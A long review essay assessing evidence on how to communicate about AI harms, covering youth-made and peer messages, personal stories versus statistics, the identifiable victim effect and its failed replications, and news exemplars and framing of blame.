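The advantage may not last. A Scottish Government publication cites a review in which peer educators did better than others at the end of drug prevention programmes but not one or two years later. *Effectiveness of facilitator-driven and peer-led educational interventions on tobacco use intention* describes a planned test in Mangalore, India, that will compare lessons from an adult with a programme that combines an adult and peer leaders. If the peers' sessions are added to the adult's, the extra teaching could explain any difference.

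These studies are also about who delivers a lesson, not who writes it. A teenager can present a script written by an adult, or the reverse, and someone scrolling through TikTok may not know who wrote it.

Young people sometimes trust experts more than their peers. In the Philadelphia survey, half of the respondents strongly trusted friends for information about mental health, while 36% strongly trusted doctors. But *Tailoring E-cigarette Health Messages by Vaping Status* (Lee, Villanti and Stevens, 2026), which tested messages about the health effects of vaping on 802 young adults, found that they trusted experts more than peers and rated the experts' messages slightly better. They trusted the US Food and Drug Administration most and influencers least.

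The two results are compatible. The teenagers in Philadelphia were thinking of their own friends, while a "peer" in an online experiment is a stranger of about the same age. The subject probably matters too. A friend may be the best person to describe calling a helpline, but not to explain what vaping does to the lungs. If this carries over to AI, a teenager could speak credibly about how classmates use chatbots but would be less convincing about the risk of losing control of AI.

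### Better ratings, same opinions

Researchers often judge whether a message works by asking people if it is engaging or convincing. Joyce and Harwood (2014), in *Context and Identification in Persuasive Mass Communication*, show why this can mislead. They had 95 American students watch a music video that warned against sexting (sending sexually explicit messages or pictures). The video came from a comedy website, but some students were told that an internet user had made it and others that it was part of a government campaign.

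Students who thought a user had made the video rated its quality 0.67 points higher on a seven-point scale. The label had no clear direct effect on their attitudes to sexting, but Joyce and Harwood found an indirect one. Students who rated the video highly felt more similar to its makers, and those who felt more similar disapproved of sexting more. However, the study randomized only the label, so students who already disapproved of sexting may have liked the video and identified with its makers for that reason.

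Ritchwood (2025), in *Community Voices Matter*, found a similar gap in an experiment on COVID-19 with 546 African American adults. Participants rated a video that community members had helped create as more relatable, motivating and attention-grabbing than one by experts, but they were no more likely to agree with its message or recommend it.

The Queensland experiment on vaping advertisements measured only ratings. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence With Youth Codesign to Create Vaping Awareness Advertisements*, Leung, Sun and colleagues (2025) had 614 Australians aged 16 to 25 rate 50 advertisements. Half came from official bodies such as the World Health Organization. The researchers made the other half with AI tools and refined them using comments from young people.

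The co-designed advertisements scored better on four of five measures, by 0.09 to 0.18 points on seven-point scales. But Leung and colleagues had set half a point as the smallest difference that would matter in practice, so by that standard the two sets were about equally good. An advertisement's subject made more difference than which set it belonged to. Advertisements about addiction were rated 0.45 points more convincing than those about social norms.

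"Co-designed" also makes the young people's part sound larger than it was. In *Co‐Designing AI‐Generated Vaping Awareness Materials With Adolescents and Young Adults*, ten of them sorted early versions of the advertisements into "effective" and "ineffective" piles, and nine others commented on revised ones. They usefully pointed out faults such as unrealistic vapes and inauthentic language. But the final experiment didn't include advertisements from before their feedback, so it can't show how much the feedback helped.

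Leung and colleagues say that such ratings are an established predictor of behaviour. But a gap this small wouldn't predict much, and Gary Chan, one of the researchers, said, "We don't actually know whether it will change their behaviour," in the University of Queensland's *AI supports quicker responses to emerging public health risks* (2025).

### Can children change their parents' minds?

The best evidence that young people can influence adults comes from a school course on climate change, not from a video. In *Children can foster climate change concern among their parents* (2019), Lawson, Stevenson and colleagues randomly assigned 15 teachers in coastal North Carolina to teach the course or to a control group. In the course, pupils aged 10 to 14 did four classroom activities and a local outdoor project, and interviewed a parent about how the weather had changed.

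The researchers surveyed 238 families before and after, using a scale of concern from −8 to 8. Children who took the course gained about 2 points more than those in the control group, and their parents gained 4.3 points more than other parents. Fathers and conservatives, who had been the least concerned, gained most, and daughters seemed more persuasive than sons. (These comparisons between groups are less secure than the main result. The published standard errors look too large for the levels of significance that the researchers report.)

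Parents changed twice as much as the children who were supposed to be influencing them, which is odd. Lawson and colleagues conclude that the course affected parents entirely by making their children more concerned. But when their statistical model is used to adjust for the change in children's concern, parents in the course group still gained about 1.6 points more than other parents. The interview could explain this, because parents used it to talk about changes they had seen for themselves.

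Some parents may also have answered with their child in mind, since the children delivered the surveys. In another experiment, *Climate Action for (My) Children*, Fornwagner and Hauser (2021) gave parents €69 each and let them spend any of it on planting trees. Parents spent 82% on average, and being observed had the largest effect when the observer was their own child. So a child's presence can change what parents do with real money, but it may also make their survey answers greener than their private opinions.

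Lawson's trial doesn't show that parents would respond to a stranger's child on TikTok. It also didn't compare the children with another messenger, such as a teacher writing to parents directly. The closest equivalent for AI would be homework in which pupils ask a parent how AI has changed their job. None of the AI projects described above has reported trying this.

### Do lawmakers listen?

The most striking case of young people influencing a government on AI came in 2020, when British teenagers demonstrated against an algorithm that set exam grades and put students from poorer families at a disadvantage. The government dropped the algorithm. Solyst and colleagues credit the demonstrations, though ministers were also under pressure from parents, teachers and members of their own party. The students had an unusually strong case because, unlike most systemic harms, this one was recent, each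 student could see it in their own results, and the government could reverse it within days.

Some of the Texas students who gave the tobacco talks also spoke at an El Paso city council meeting in favour of banning e-cigarettes in parks. Louis Brown, who studied the programme, told Popular Science that officials "responded to them in a different way than when adults spoke". This is Brown's impression, and he supports the approach. Nobody tested whether the students changed how the officials voted.

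### Who decides what young people say?

Adults usually control the subject, the funding and what gets published, even when young people do the filming. In its call for entries, *Help Shape the Future of AI*, AI4ALL asked for work on the environment, jobs and human connection, and suggested a question for each theme, such as whether AI is "worth the cost to the planet". The organisers also select which contributors appear in the documentary. A young person whose main fear was extinction, or who had no fears, could still send something in, but the call gave them less to respond to.

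The archive therefore can't show what young Americans in general think about AI. AI4ALL doesn't present it as a poll, but does offer it to policymakers as a way to understand young people's views. AI4ALL has also received money from Google's charitable arm and from Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Viewers should know about this funding, although it doesn't show that anyone in the industry influenced DEFINE, which has a different funder.

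Adult control has benefits too. According to Poynter, all content from the Teen Creator Network must meet MediaWise's editorial standards, which should keep false claims out of videos meant to correct misinformation. In Philadelphia, the interns voted on the subject and set the criteria for choosing a helpline, while adults taught them how to design a survey and analysed most of the data.

The Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund went further and gave leaders of four youth groups seats on its grant-making committee. All four groups were among the 24 it funded in 2026, so sharing power this way also requires clear rules about conflicts of interest.

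If a campaign's only aim is to persuade, good advice from young people may be enough, without putting them in charge. The "truth" campaign hired young adults to interview teenagers and had a youth board review its plans, but adults chose the subject and paid professionals to make the advertisements. The evidence that it reduced a harmful behaviour is stronger than the evidence for any youth-made campaign described here. Letting young people choose the message is easier to justify on grounds of fairness, or by what they learn from doing it.

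### The cost of telling a painful story

A personal story can harm the person who tells it more than the organisation that publishes it. A 19-year-old who describes in a video how they depended on a chatbot during a breakdown may be mocked straight away, and an employer may find the video years later. None of the studies above measured such harm, so its frequency is unknown.

Some of the researchers took precautions to protect participants' privacy. Solyst and colleagues told their teenagers not to enter personal information into the AI systems and didn't record the whole session. The Philadelphia researchers kept survey answers separate from the addresses they needed to send out gifts. Their interns also explained that some students avoid asking for help because they fear that confiding in a professional could lead to being taken from their families or put in an institution. Students with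 that fear have even more reason not to share something personal on camera.

AI4ALL invites contributors to describe how AI affects their "most intimate relationships" and offers $500 to the best entry on each theme and to everyone who appears in the film. Paying contributors is fairer than asking them to work for nothing, but it may tempt someone short of money to reveal more than they otherwise would. The call for entries doesn't mention emotional support or a way to withdraw a story later, though the project may provide both.

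Contributors to DEFINE are adults, but the Teen Creator Network accepts members from the age of 13. In the Texas talks, school pupils described relatives who smoked, and those relatives may not have agreed to be in the story. An organiser could let young people change identifying details, show them the final edit and remove the story if they change their minds. Removing a popular video may not be enough, because other people may already have copied it.

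## Are personal stories more persuasive than statistics?

Asking someone to tell a painful story in public is easier to justify if the story persuades people better than figures would. On average, stories seem slightly better than other messages at changing people's attitudes and intentions, but they have no clear advantage in changing what people believe to be true. Later research has also seriously weakened the best-known evidence for the power of a single victim, a set of experiments on charitable giving.

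### How a story might persuade

A campaign against software that decides who gets disability benefits could publish the software's error rate or tell the story of a woman whose payments stopped without warning. Psychologists have several explanations for why the story might be more persuasive, and each leads to a different prediction.

Narrative transportation is being so absorbed in a story that readers notice it more than their surroundings. They picture the scenes and want to know what happens next. If absorption is what persuades them, a phone call halfway through should make the story less persuasive, even if they finish reading it afterward.

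Another explanation is that stories reduce counter-arguing. People who notice that a message is trying to persuade them tend to think of objections, but a reader who is wondering whether the woman in a story will lose her flat may not look for flaws in the campaign's case. If so, stories should have the biggest advantage over statistics among people who disagree with the campaign, because supporters have few objections anyway. The advantage should shrink if readers know in advance that the story is meant to persuade them.

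Identification means taking a character's point of view. If this is what makes stories persuasive, the same events should have more effect when they happen to someone the reader can imagine being. Arousing emotion may not require a plot. A name and a photograph could be enough to make the reader sympathetic, and the effect should weaken if something prompts the reader to think analytically.

These explanations can also be steps in one process. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, describe the usual theory, in which absorption and identification persuade people partly by reducing counter-arguing. They combined the results of earlier experiments in a meta-analysis and found that stories absorbed people more than other messages did. But absorption accounted for only about 0.01 of the 0.14 standard deviations by which stories were more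 persuasive. Few of the experiments had measured absorption, so that estimate is rough.

### One girl or three million children

The identifiable victim effect is the claimed tendency to respond more to one known victim than to many anonymous ones. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) is its most famous demonstration. The researchers paid people at a university in Pennsylvania five one-dollar notes to fill in an unrelated survey, then handed each person an envelope and a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children.

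One version of the letter gave figures about hunger in Africa, including that food shortages were affecting more than three million children in Malawi. Another had a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. In one experiment, half the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. In another experiment, some participants got both Rokia's story and the figures.

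| What people read | Average gift, experiment with the lesson (121 people) | Average gift, experiment with the combined letter (159 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Figures | $1.17 | $1.14 |
| Rokia's story | $2.83 | $2.38 |
| Figures, after the lesson | $1.26 | not tested |
| Rokia's story, after the lesson | $1.36 | not tested |
| Rokia's story with the figures | not tested | $1.43 |

Rokia's story alone raised more than twice as much money as the statistics. Small and colleagues tested whether teaching people about this inconsistency would correct it. It did, but only because people gave less to Rokia. They didn't give noticeably more to the millions described in the statistics.

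A further experiment tested the role of emotion. Some people did arithmetic problems before reading the letter, while others wrote down what they felt on hearing words such as "baby". The arithmetic group gave Rokia $1.19 on average and the other group gave $2.34. Both groups gave about $1.50 in response to the figures. This is what the emotional explanation predicts. But in the experiment with the lesson, people who read about Rokia didn't report clearly stronger feelings than people who read the figures, although their feelings were more closely related to how much they gave.

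Emotion may not be the only cause. The letter said that any donation would go to Rokia, while people who read the statistics might reasonably have doubted that a dollar would make any difference to millions. *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) had already discussed four possible causes, including one that later research took up, which is that people respond to proportions. Ten deaths in a village of 200 cause more alarm than ten in a country of millions, and a single identified victim makes up the whole group at risk. AI campaigns rarely ask for money to rescue a particular person, so even a real effect on donations might not carry over to beliefs about risk or support for a law.

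### What later studies found

The experiment with the lesson had only about 30 people in each group, and small experiments often exaggerate effects. A 2016 meta-analysis of 41 results from 22 experiments found a much weaker effect, a correlation of 0.05 between seeing an identified victim and helping. Gifts in Small and colleagues' experiments typically varied by about $2 around the average, so a correlation of 0.05 amounts to a difference of roughly 20 cents in the average gift, compared with $1.66 in their first result.

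The effect was reliable mainly under narrow conditions, such as when people were asked to give money to a poor child who was shown in a photograph and was not to blame for their situation. Rokia fits that description well, but an adult rejected by hiring software does not.

Even 20 cents may be an overestimate, because journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. One of the biggest studies in the meta-analysis had 12,802 participants and found a correlation of 0.004, equivalent to less than two cents on the same scale. When Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data and allowed for publication bias, the average correlation fell to 0.002. The data were about 15 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

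Maier and colleagues (2024) also retested Small and colleagues' idea with new participants. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the attempt as failed. In the original experiment, reading about Rokia rather than the figures accounted for about 6% of the variation in people's gifts. In the replication it accounted for none, and the margin of error allows for 0.3% at most.

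A classic experiment by Kogut and Ritov, with 120 participants, found that people would give most to a single sick child with a name and a face. A separate team repeated it with 1,835 Americans, and neither identifying the victims nor reducing their number from eight to one made a clear difference. Participants in the repeat said what they would give from an imaginary $5, so the result is weaker evidence about real money.

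Some research still supports a related idea. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis covering 13,259 people, found that people helped less when there were more victims. But that compares one victim with many, and a group can have names and faces too. Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, still calls the identifiable victim effect "one of the most robust findings in moral psychology", which is hard to defend after the failed replications.

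### What reviews of stories and statistics show

A story can do more than identify a victim, so stories may still persuade people despite the failed replications. A larger body of research compares stories with messages that give facts or arguments. It separately measures the effects on beliefs (what people think is true), attitudes (how favourably they see something) and intentions (what they plan to do).

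*The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015), a meta-analysis of health messages, found that statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, while stories influenced intentions more. Its explanation was that beliefs and attitudes depend mainly on reasoning, and intentions more on feeling. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) found similar results for environmental messages, except that stories also raised risk perception. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) reviewed experiments on films, television and radio.

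| Review | Beliefs | Attitudes | Intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* | Statistics stronger | Statistics stronger | Stories stronger |
| Oschatz and Marker | No clear difference | Stories stronger | Stories stronger |
| Choi and colleagues | Stories raise risk perception | Statistics help in some conditions | Stories raise them |
| Rahmani and colleagues | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

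When stories are more persuasive, the advantage is small. In Oschatz and Marker's review, stories shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations more than the other messages did, measured immediately afterwards. If opinions follow a bell curve, the average person who got the story was more persuaded than about 57% of those who got the other message, compared with 50% if there were no difference. For beliefs, the difference was 0.02 standard deviations, which is close to zero.

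Oschatz and Marker included only experiments that questioned people again, on average two months later. Stories were still ahead by 0.19 standard deviations on attitudes, 0.13 on intentions and 0.15 on behaviour. But these figures measure the gap between two messages, so both messages could lose much of their effect over two months while the gap stayed the same. Oschatz and Marker think this is roughly what happens.

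Rahmani and colleagues compared stories with no message or an unrelated one, and found an overall effect of 0.24 standard deviations. When they compared stories with other messages containing the same information, the estimate was almost as large, at 0.23. But that estimate came from only 14 comparisons, and its margin of error ran from −0.13 to 0.60. They concluded that nobody has yet proved stories are better.

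Oschatz and Marker's overall figure of 0.14 falls well inside that margin, so the two results are compatible. The reviews differ mostly in how certain their findings are. The disagreement over attitudes between the 2015 review and Oschatz and Marker's is more serious, and it may arise because they compared stories with different things. The 2015 review compared them with statistics. Oschatz and Marker compared them with any message that gave reasons and evidence, including brochures and classroom material, and it is easier for a story to be more persuasive than a dull brochure than to be more persuasive than a striking statistic.

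The medium probably also matters. Shen, Sheer and Li (2015) combined 25 studies of health stories and found that the stories had an effect in audio and video but not in print. Choi and colleagues found that video strengthened the effect of stories on risk perception, and that statistics had a larger effect on attitudes when they were about the local area. A count of nearby workers who have lost their jobs to AI might therefore change attitudes more than a global estimate.

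Campaigners who want people to see AI as a more important issue have less evidence to rely on. Only four of the studies Rahmani and colleagues reviewed measured how important people thought an issue was, and the result was too uncertain to show an effect. Laboratory results also call for caution, because stories had an average effect of 0.32 standard deviations in laboratories but 0.11 in field experiments, and the field figure could be due to chance.

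Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories could be that more people choose to watch them. In several experiments, participants enjoyed stories more than equivalent factual messages. But none of the experiments that compared the two let people skip the message, as they can when a video about AI appears in their feed. If twice as many people watch a story as watch a factual message, the story can be the better choice for a campaign even if it is no more persuasive to each viewer.

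### Stories about AI

An honours thesis by Tabi Ward compared personal stories about AI risks with statistics. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a blog post about the results, reports that 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one short story about a risk such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or chemical weapons designed with AI. The story for each risk had two versions, one about an individual victim and one that used statistics to show the scale of the problem. The researchers drafted the stories with ChatGPT in June 2023 and edited them to keep features such as length and tone consistent.

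Concern about AI rose after every story, but the post mentions no control group that read nothing, so the comparison between versions is better evidence. The stories about individuals left readers 0.06 points more concerned than the statistical ones did, equivalent to six in every hundred readers giving an answer one point higher. Allowing for the margin of error, the difference could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.12 points.

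This very small effect is weak support for the post's advice to "make it vivid". Readers rated the stories about individuals as more vivid (a chart caption in the post states the opposite, apparently by mistake). Vividness statistically accounted for about two-thirds of the gap, and how controllable the risk seemed accounted for none of it. But the study didn't vary vividness independently, so readers may have called a story vivid because it had worried them.

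The most compelling story was about a named victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was also the only story about an invented future event; the others came from news reports. A nerve agent is far deadlier than a mistaken match by a facial recognition camera, so the stories differed in vividness, severity and truth all at once. Readers may have responded to how the story was told, to how terrible the harm was, or to details that a fiction writer was free to choose.

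A better experiment would vary these features separately. Researchers could describe the same event through one person or through statistics, tell some readers that it happened and others that it is imaginary, and then repeat this with a milder harm. Comparing the eight versions would show how much each feature adds.

The stories also date from a time when most people had heard little about chatbots harming anyone. Later studies of AI messages have tested somewhat different things. Hou and colleagues tested alarming articles, not stories about individuals. The AI experts who read texts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* responded best to an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about aligning AI with human goals. The first-person message about an AI therapist failed in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues, so a personal voice doesn't guarantee success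 either.

The most careful recent experiments used stories in which participants were the main characters. For *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that asks people about their lives and then helps them write a story in which a policy risk has come true for them. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about a long wait for a medical specialist after cuts to science funding. The other, with 894, was about a cyberattack on satellites. Control groups read an expert's story on the same issue or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

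| Effect of writing a personal story, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt, compared with reading the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with reading the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

The personal stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but only the satellite story changed policy attitudes much. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because satellite security divides people less. But they had changed the attitude questions between experiments, which could explain part of the difference. People who knew little about the issue beforehand generally responded most.

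These experiments also cast doubt on absorption as the main explanation. In the statistical model, the personal stories affected attitudes mostly by making the issue feel relevant to people's own lives. Absorption added little, and only when the issue also felt more relevant. This finding is suggestive, because the experiments randomised the stories but not the feelings. If the same holds for AI, imagining their own job application going wrong may affect readers more than a well-told story about a stranger's.

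### Is it honest to invent a victim?

The success of the nerve-agent story could encourage campaigners to invent victims of future disasters. The best argument for doing so is that a harm which hasn't happened yet has no real victims. If campaigns could show only real people, audiences would see people harmed by deepfakes and chatbots but get only abstract descriptions of catastrophe, however likely it was. *The Day After* used invented Midwesterners to show nuclear war, and it gave viewers a more realistic idea of the aftermath than some officials had.

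Fiction can also help people think of dangers, though it doesn't prove them. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) uses stories as a starting point to help people ask and document what might go wrong with medical AI systems.

The best argument against using invented victims is that their stories would persuade just as well if the danger didn't exist. A true story at least proves that something can happen, but an invented one doesn't, and its writer can keep adding details until it is frightening enough. The vividness study accepts that this can go too far, and suggests that the television series *Chernobyl* may have done so for nuclear power. It takes no position on whether more concern about AI would be good.

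Small and colleagues offer a partial defence of appeals that distort people's priorities. Money given to one famous victim might save more lives elsewhere, but without such victims people might give less in total, which is why charities show a child on their posters. This defence is weaker for AI, because a law that responds to a misunderstood danger may protect nobody, whereas a donation can feed someone whatever the donor's reason for giving it. Stories about real victims can also mislead people about how common a harm is and who is to blame for it.

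Saying clearly that a story is fictional answers part of the objection and may not make it much less persuasive. Ashkinaze and colleagues' participants knew they were writing about imaginary events, and the satellite story still changed their attitudes. Hiding that a story is fictional looks riskier. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), participants trusted stories based on people's experiences more than stories dominated by opinions, but several were upset to learn that AI had written what they read. People would probably be more upset to learn that a victim they had read about never existed.

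The audience still can't tell from a label how likely the event is, so a campaign also has to give whatever figures exist or say that experts disagree. Campaigners have little reason to think that including figures would reduce support. Small and colleagues found that adding figures to Rokia's story cut donations by 40%, but later researchers couldn't reproduce the advantage that her story had over the figures.

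## Do personal stories lead people to misjudge harms built into a system?

Personal stories can badly distort people's sense of how common a harm is, even when the same article gives the correct figures. The evidence that stories make people blame individuals for faults in a system is weaker, and showing how the system works may prevent this. Stories also tend to leave out harms with no visible victim, but people often overlook those harms whether or not they have read a story.

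Critics often treat these complaints as one, although each describes a different error and needs its own test. For example, three people might read a news report about a man who loses his disability benefit because of faulty software. The first might conclude that this happens to one claimant in five, when it happens to one in a thousand. The second might blame the man for filling in a form badly, when the fault lies in how the agency set up the software. The third might understand the case correctly but never think about the software that sets insurance prices, because its victims haven't been in the news.

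### Misjudging how common a harm is

Journalists often illustrate a wider problem with an individual case, which researchers call an exemplar. Since the 1990s, Dolf Zillmann, Hans-Bernd Brosius, Rhonda Gibson and others have tested how exemplars affect the way people see the whole problem. They argue that people judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, and that a victim's ordeal is easier to remember than a percentage.

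One of the clearest tests is Gibson and Zillmann's *Exaggerated Versus Representative Exemplification in News Reports* (1994), in which participants read a magazine-style article about carjacking. According to the encyclopedia article *News Effects*, every version included the risks to victims. Some versions gave percentages: under 1% of carjackings killed someone, about 4% caused crippling injuries, about 20% minor injuries and about 75% trivial ones. Others only described in words which outcomes were more common.

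Each version also described two carjackings in vivid detail. Depending on the version, the victims died, suffered crippling injuries, had minor injuries or came to no real harm. People who read about the most violent cases greatly overestimated how often carjackings kill or cripple someone and greatly underestimated how often they do little harm. Printing the exact percentages didn't prevent the error, which was larger among people who answered a week later.

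The problem was the choice of cases rather than the use of cases. *Effects of exemplification in news reports on the perception of social issues* (1996) describes a similar experiment with an article about struggling American farmers. Readers' estimates of how many farms were failing were least accurate when the article described only failing farms, and most accurate when it described failing and successful farms in their true proportions. These differences remained one or two weeks later.

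That remedy works for farms, but it is impractical for rare harms. If a harm affects one chatbot user in 1,000, a representative article would need 999 uneventful stories for every story about a victim. A campaign also has little reason to feature people the technology helped.

These effects on estimates can be large. Scherr, Müller and Fast (2013), in *Do Third-Person Perceptions Amplify Exemplification Effects?*, estimate the effect in Brosius and Bathelt's experiments at 0.49 to 1.09 standard deviations, depending on the topic. In Oschatz and Marker's review, stories were only 0.14 standard deviations more persuasive than other messages. The two figures measure different things, but they fit a pattern Scherr and colleagues describe, in which individual examples change people's view of what the public thinks more than they change people's own opinions. A story could therefore give someone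 a wrong idea of the world without persuading them to support the campaign.

The evidence across many studies is less solid than these figures suggest, because researchers often take several measurements from the same participants, and the average effect looks less certain after allowing for that. Much of the research also measures persuasion instead of accuracy, and a message can persuade people more without making them more mistaken. Bigsby and Bigman, for example, combined 26 studies with 5,480 participants and found that messages with exemplars were more persuasive than messages without them.

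Figures that are easy to notice and remember can also compete with cases. In *The effect of popular exemplars and expert account base-rate information* (2012), a study of television news, figures influenced viewers' estimates of public opinion more than ordinary people's views did, provided that an expert gave them on camera. Viewers found the experts and the ordinary people equally trustworthy and engaging, but thought the experts knew far more. Kinnally, Burkett and colleagues (2014), in *Exemplars Can Affect Readers’ Judgment About News Story*, found that a photograph in an article about hunger in Florida could mislead readers, and that a pie chart of the true figures corrected some of the error. Scherr and colleagues add that skill with numbers makes a difference, unlike most other personal characteristics.

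A campaign about AI could follow this advice by having a researcher say the error rate aloud alongside the victim, but often nobody knows the rate. Gibson and Zillmann's readers misjudged the risks even though they had the correct figures, whereas someone who reads about a person harmed by a chatbot usually has no figure at all. The story may still change their estimate, but without a reliable count nobody can show that the new estimate is less accurate than the old one.

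### Blaming a person instead of a system

The idea that stories shift blame towards individuals comes mainly from the political scientist Shanto Iyengar. His book *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991) describes experiments on how television news affects whom viewers hold responsible for problems such as crime, terrorism, poverty, unemployment and racial inequality. Some reports used an episodic frame, which presents an issue through one person or event, such as a family that can't pay its heating bill. Others used a thematic frame, which presents it through trends, causes and context, such as a rise in poverty after a cut in benefits.

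*How Citizens Think about National Issues*, an earlier article by Iyengar based on experiments in Suffolk County, New York, also distinguishes between who caused a problem and who should relieve it. In the case of AI, someone may blame a teenager for making a fake nude picture of a classmate and still think that the company behind the software should prevent such pictures.

Iyengar (1996), in *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues*, reported that episodic television reports, which focus on particular cases or events, led viewers to hold individuals responsible. He argued that television's reliance on such reports hides the connection between national problems, such as poverty and terrorism, and what political leaders do about them.

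Springer and Harwood (2014), in *The Influence of Episodic and Thematic Frames on Policy and Group Attitudes*, point out that Iyengar's results on blame went in the predicted direction but weren't statistically significant. They also cite a criticism by Shah and colleagues that his comparison mixed two differences. An episodic report usually covers one event instead of a lasting problem, and one person instead of society. These don't always go together, since a report about a day-long software failure across a hospital covers one event but many people.

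Springer and Harwood ran their own test with 197 American students. Three groups read articles in favour of abolishing Social Security, the US government's pension programme, and a fourth read about bees. One of the three articles used figures and trends. The other two each told the story of a retired man who wanted to abolish the programme. One man was a wealthy former chief executive, and the other was a 65-year-old whose memory problems had forced him to retire. The students gave all their answers on five-point scales:

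| What students read | Support for Social Security | Older people's responsibility for their own retirement | Government's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story of the chief executive | 3.58 | 4.12 | 3.08 |
| Story of the man with memory problems | 3.48 | 3.87 | 3.43 |
| Figures and trends | 3.81 | 3.62 | 3.43 |
| Article about bees | 3.74 | 3.96 | 3.39 |

Both stories lowered support for Social Security more than the figures did. About 24% of the effect of the executive's story came through a stronger belief that older people should provide for themselves, and about 19% through a weaker belief that the government should. The other man's story was at least as persuasive, but neither belief explained its effect, so stories can change minds about a policy without changing whom people hold responsible.

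Comparison with the bee article makes the result look even weaker. Students who read about the executive didn't hold individuals clearly more responsible than students who read about bees. Those who read the statistics held individuals least responsible, so the statistics may have drawn attention away from individuals at least as much as the executive's story drew it towards them. The executive also praised hard work and self-reliance, so some students may have been responding to his argument and not to the format.

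The strongest evidence that personal stories lead people to misplace blame comes from health research. In two experiments by Barry, Brescoll and Gollust, people who read about one child's obesity supported policies against childhood obesity less than people who read a general account, partly because they blamed the child. This result may be unusually easy to produce with obesity, since many people already see it as a personal failing.

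Which person a story features probably matters as much as whether it features one at all. *Cognitive Biases and Communication Strength in Social Networks*, a Danish study of how people remember and pass on news, used two stories about the same proposed cut in welfare benefits. One featured a 31-year-old man who spent most of his day playing computer games. The other featured a single mother of three who had a back injury and anxiety but wanted to work. Both had lived on benefits for 11 years. The researchers chose these two people because earlier studies suggested that Danes see young men as undeserving of benefits and single mothers as deserving. Both stories are episodic, but readers would probably blame the man more readily than the mother.

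Campaigns about AI can also choose which stories to tell. A story about a lawyer who submitted court cases invented by a chatbot makes it easy to blame the lawyer. Readers have little reason to blame a child whose school wrongly accused her of cheating because of detection software, but they might still blame her teacher and overlook the company that sold the school the software.

### Does it help to show the system at work?

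A story can follow one person and still explain the causes of their situation. Skurka, Niederdeppe and Winett (2020), in *There's More to the Story*, tested such stories with 1,975 American adults. Some read about Cynthia, a mother in Philadelphia who struggles to feed her daughter well because the nearby shops sell mostly fast food and snacks. Others read the same account of the city's neighbourhoods, with no main character. Both versions described the lack of supermarkets and the constant junk-food advertising, then explained how local organisations brought in supermarkets and farmers' markets and helped corner shops sell healthier food. A control group read nothing.

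Both stories raised average support for policies such as helping supermarkets open in poorer areas. On a seven-point scale, support was 5.22 after Cynthia's story, 5.13 after the neighbourhood story and 4.92 in the control group. The difference between the two stories could be due to chance. Readers of Cynthia's story wrote down slightly more thoughts about causes outside a person's control, although Skurka and colleagues had expected them to think less about such causes.

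Cynthia's story also made readers feel more warmth and concern, and more able to see things from the character's point of view. People who felt this way supported the policies more. Yet her story had no clear overall advantage, so something the researchers didn't measure must have offset this effect. They cite an earlier study by Gross that found similar opposing effects. An emotional response to a person may win support that a general account can't, while the general account makes the case for a policy more directly.

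Individual stories may work better with sceptics, but the evidence is weak. Among Republicans, Cynthia's story raised support by 0.33 points, while the neighbourhood story's effect of 0.24 points could have been due to chance. These effects are too close to show that one story worked better than the other. The sample was also mostly white, with an average age of 58.

These results suggest that a story can avoid misplaced blame by explaining the system, but they don't prove it, because the experiment didn't test a version of Cynthia's story without that explanation. In an earlier experiment by Zhou and Niederdeppe, people who read about one obese teenager thought less about outside causes than people who read about a group of them, although both versions mentioned the same policy solutions. A story may therefore need to show the causes affecting the character throughout, rather than just mention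 a solution at the end.

Adding figures to a personal story may help readers connect it to causes outside the person. Skurka and colleagues describe an experiment with American state legislators in which a personal story came with a map of areas that lacked healthy food. With the map, the legislators thought more about outside causes and argued against them less.

For AI, this would mean tracing a decision back to where someone made it. A weak story about a woman who loses her benefits might end with an official apologising and restoring the payments. A better one would explain that the agency had bought software to find fraud, that the software treated irregular earnings as suspicious, and that no official had to check its decisions. It could end with a rule requiring such checks. Cynthia's story took fewer than 400 words, so this is possible even in a short article.

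Even the better version wouldn't tell readers how many other people had lost their benefits. Explaining the cause may prevent misplaced blame, but readers need a number to correct a false idea of how common the harm is.

### Harms that nobody sees

Suppose a government uses software to score five million applications for housing support. The software wrongly rejects 2% of them, which harms 100,000 people, and correctly rejects another million. All 1.1 million rejected applicants get the same letter saying they don't qualify, and one letter in 11 is wrong. Few of the people wrongly rejected can tell, because they can't see their score or compare their application with anyone else's.

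If a system makes errors in 100,000 people's cases and 1,000 of them appeal and win, the official record will show only 1,000 errors. A newspaper might find one of those 1,000 people and tell that person's story well. Readers would then know about one victim, and some might think the case was a fluke. People who judged by the cases they had heard about would underestimate a common, quiet harm, whereas the readers in Gibson and Zillmann's study overestimated a rare, dramatic one.

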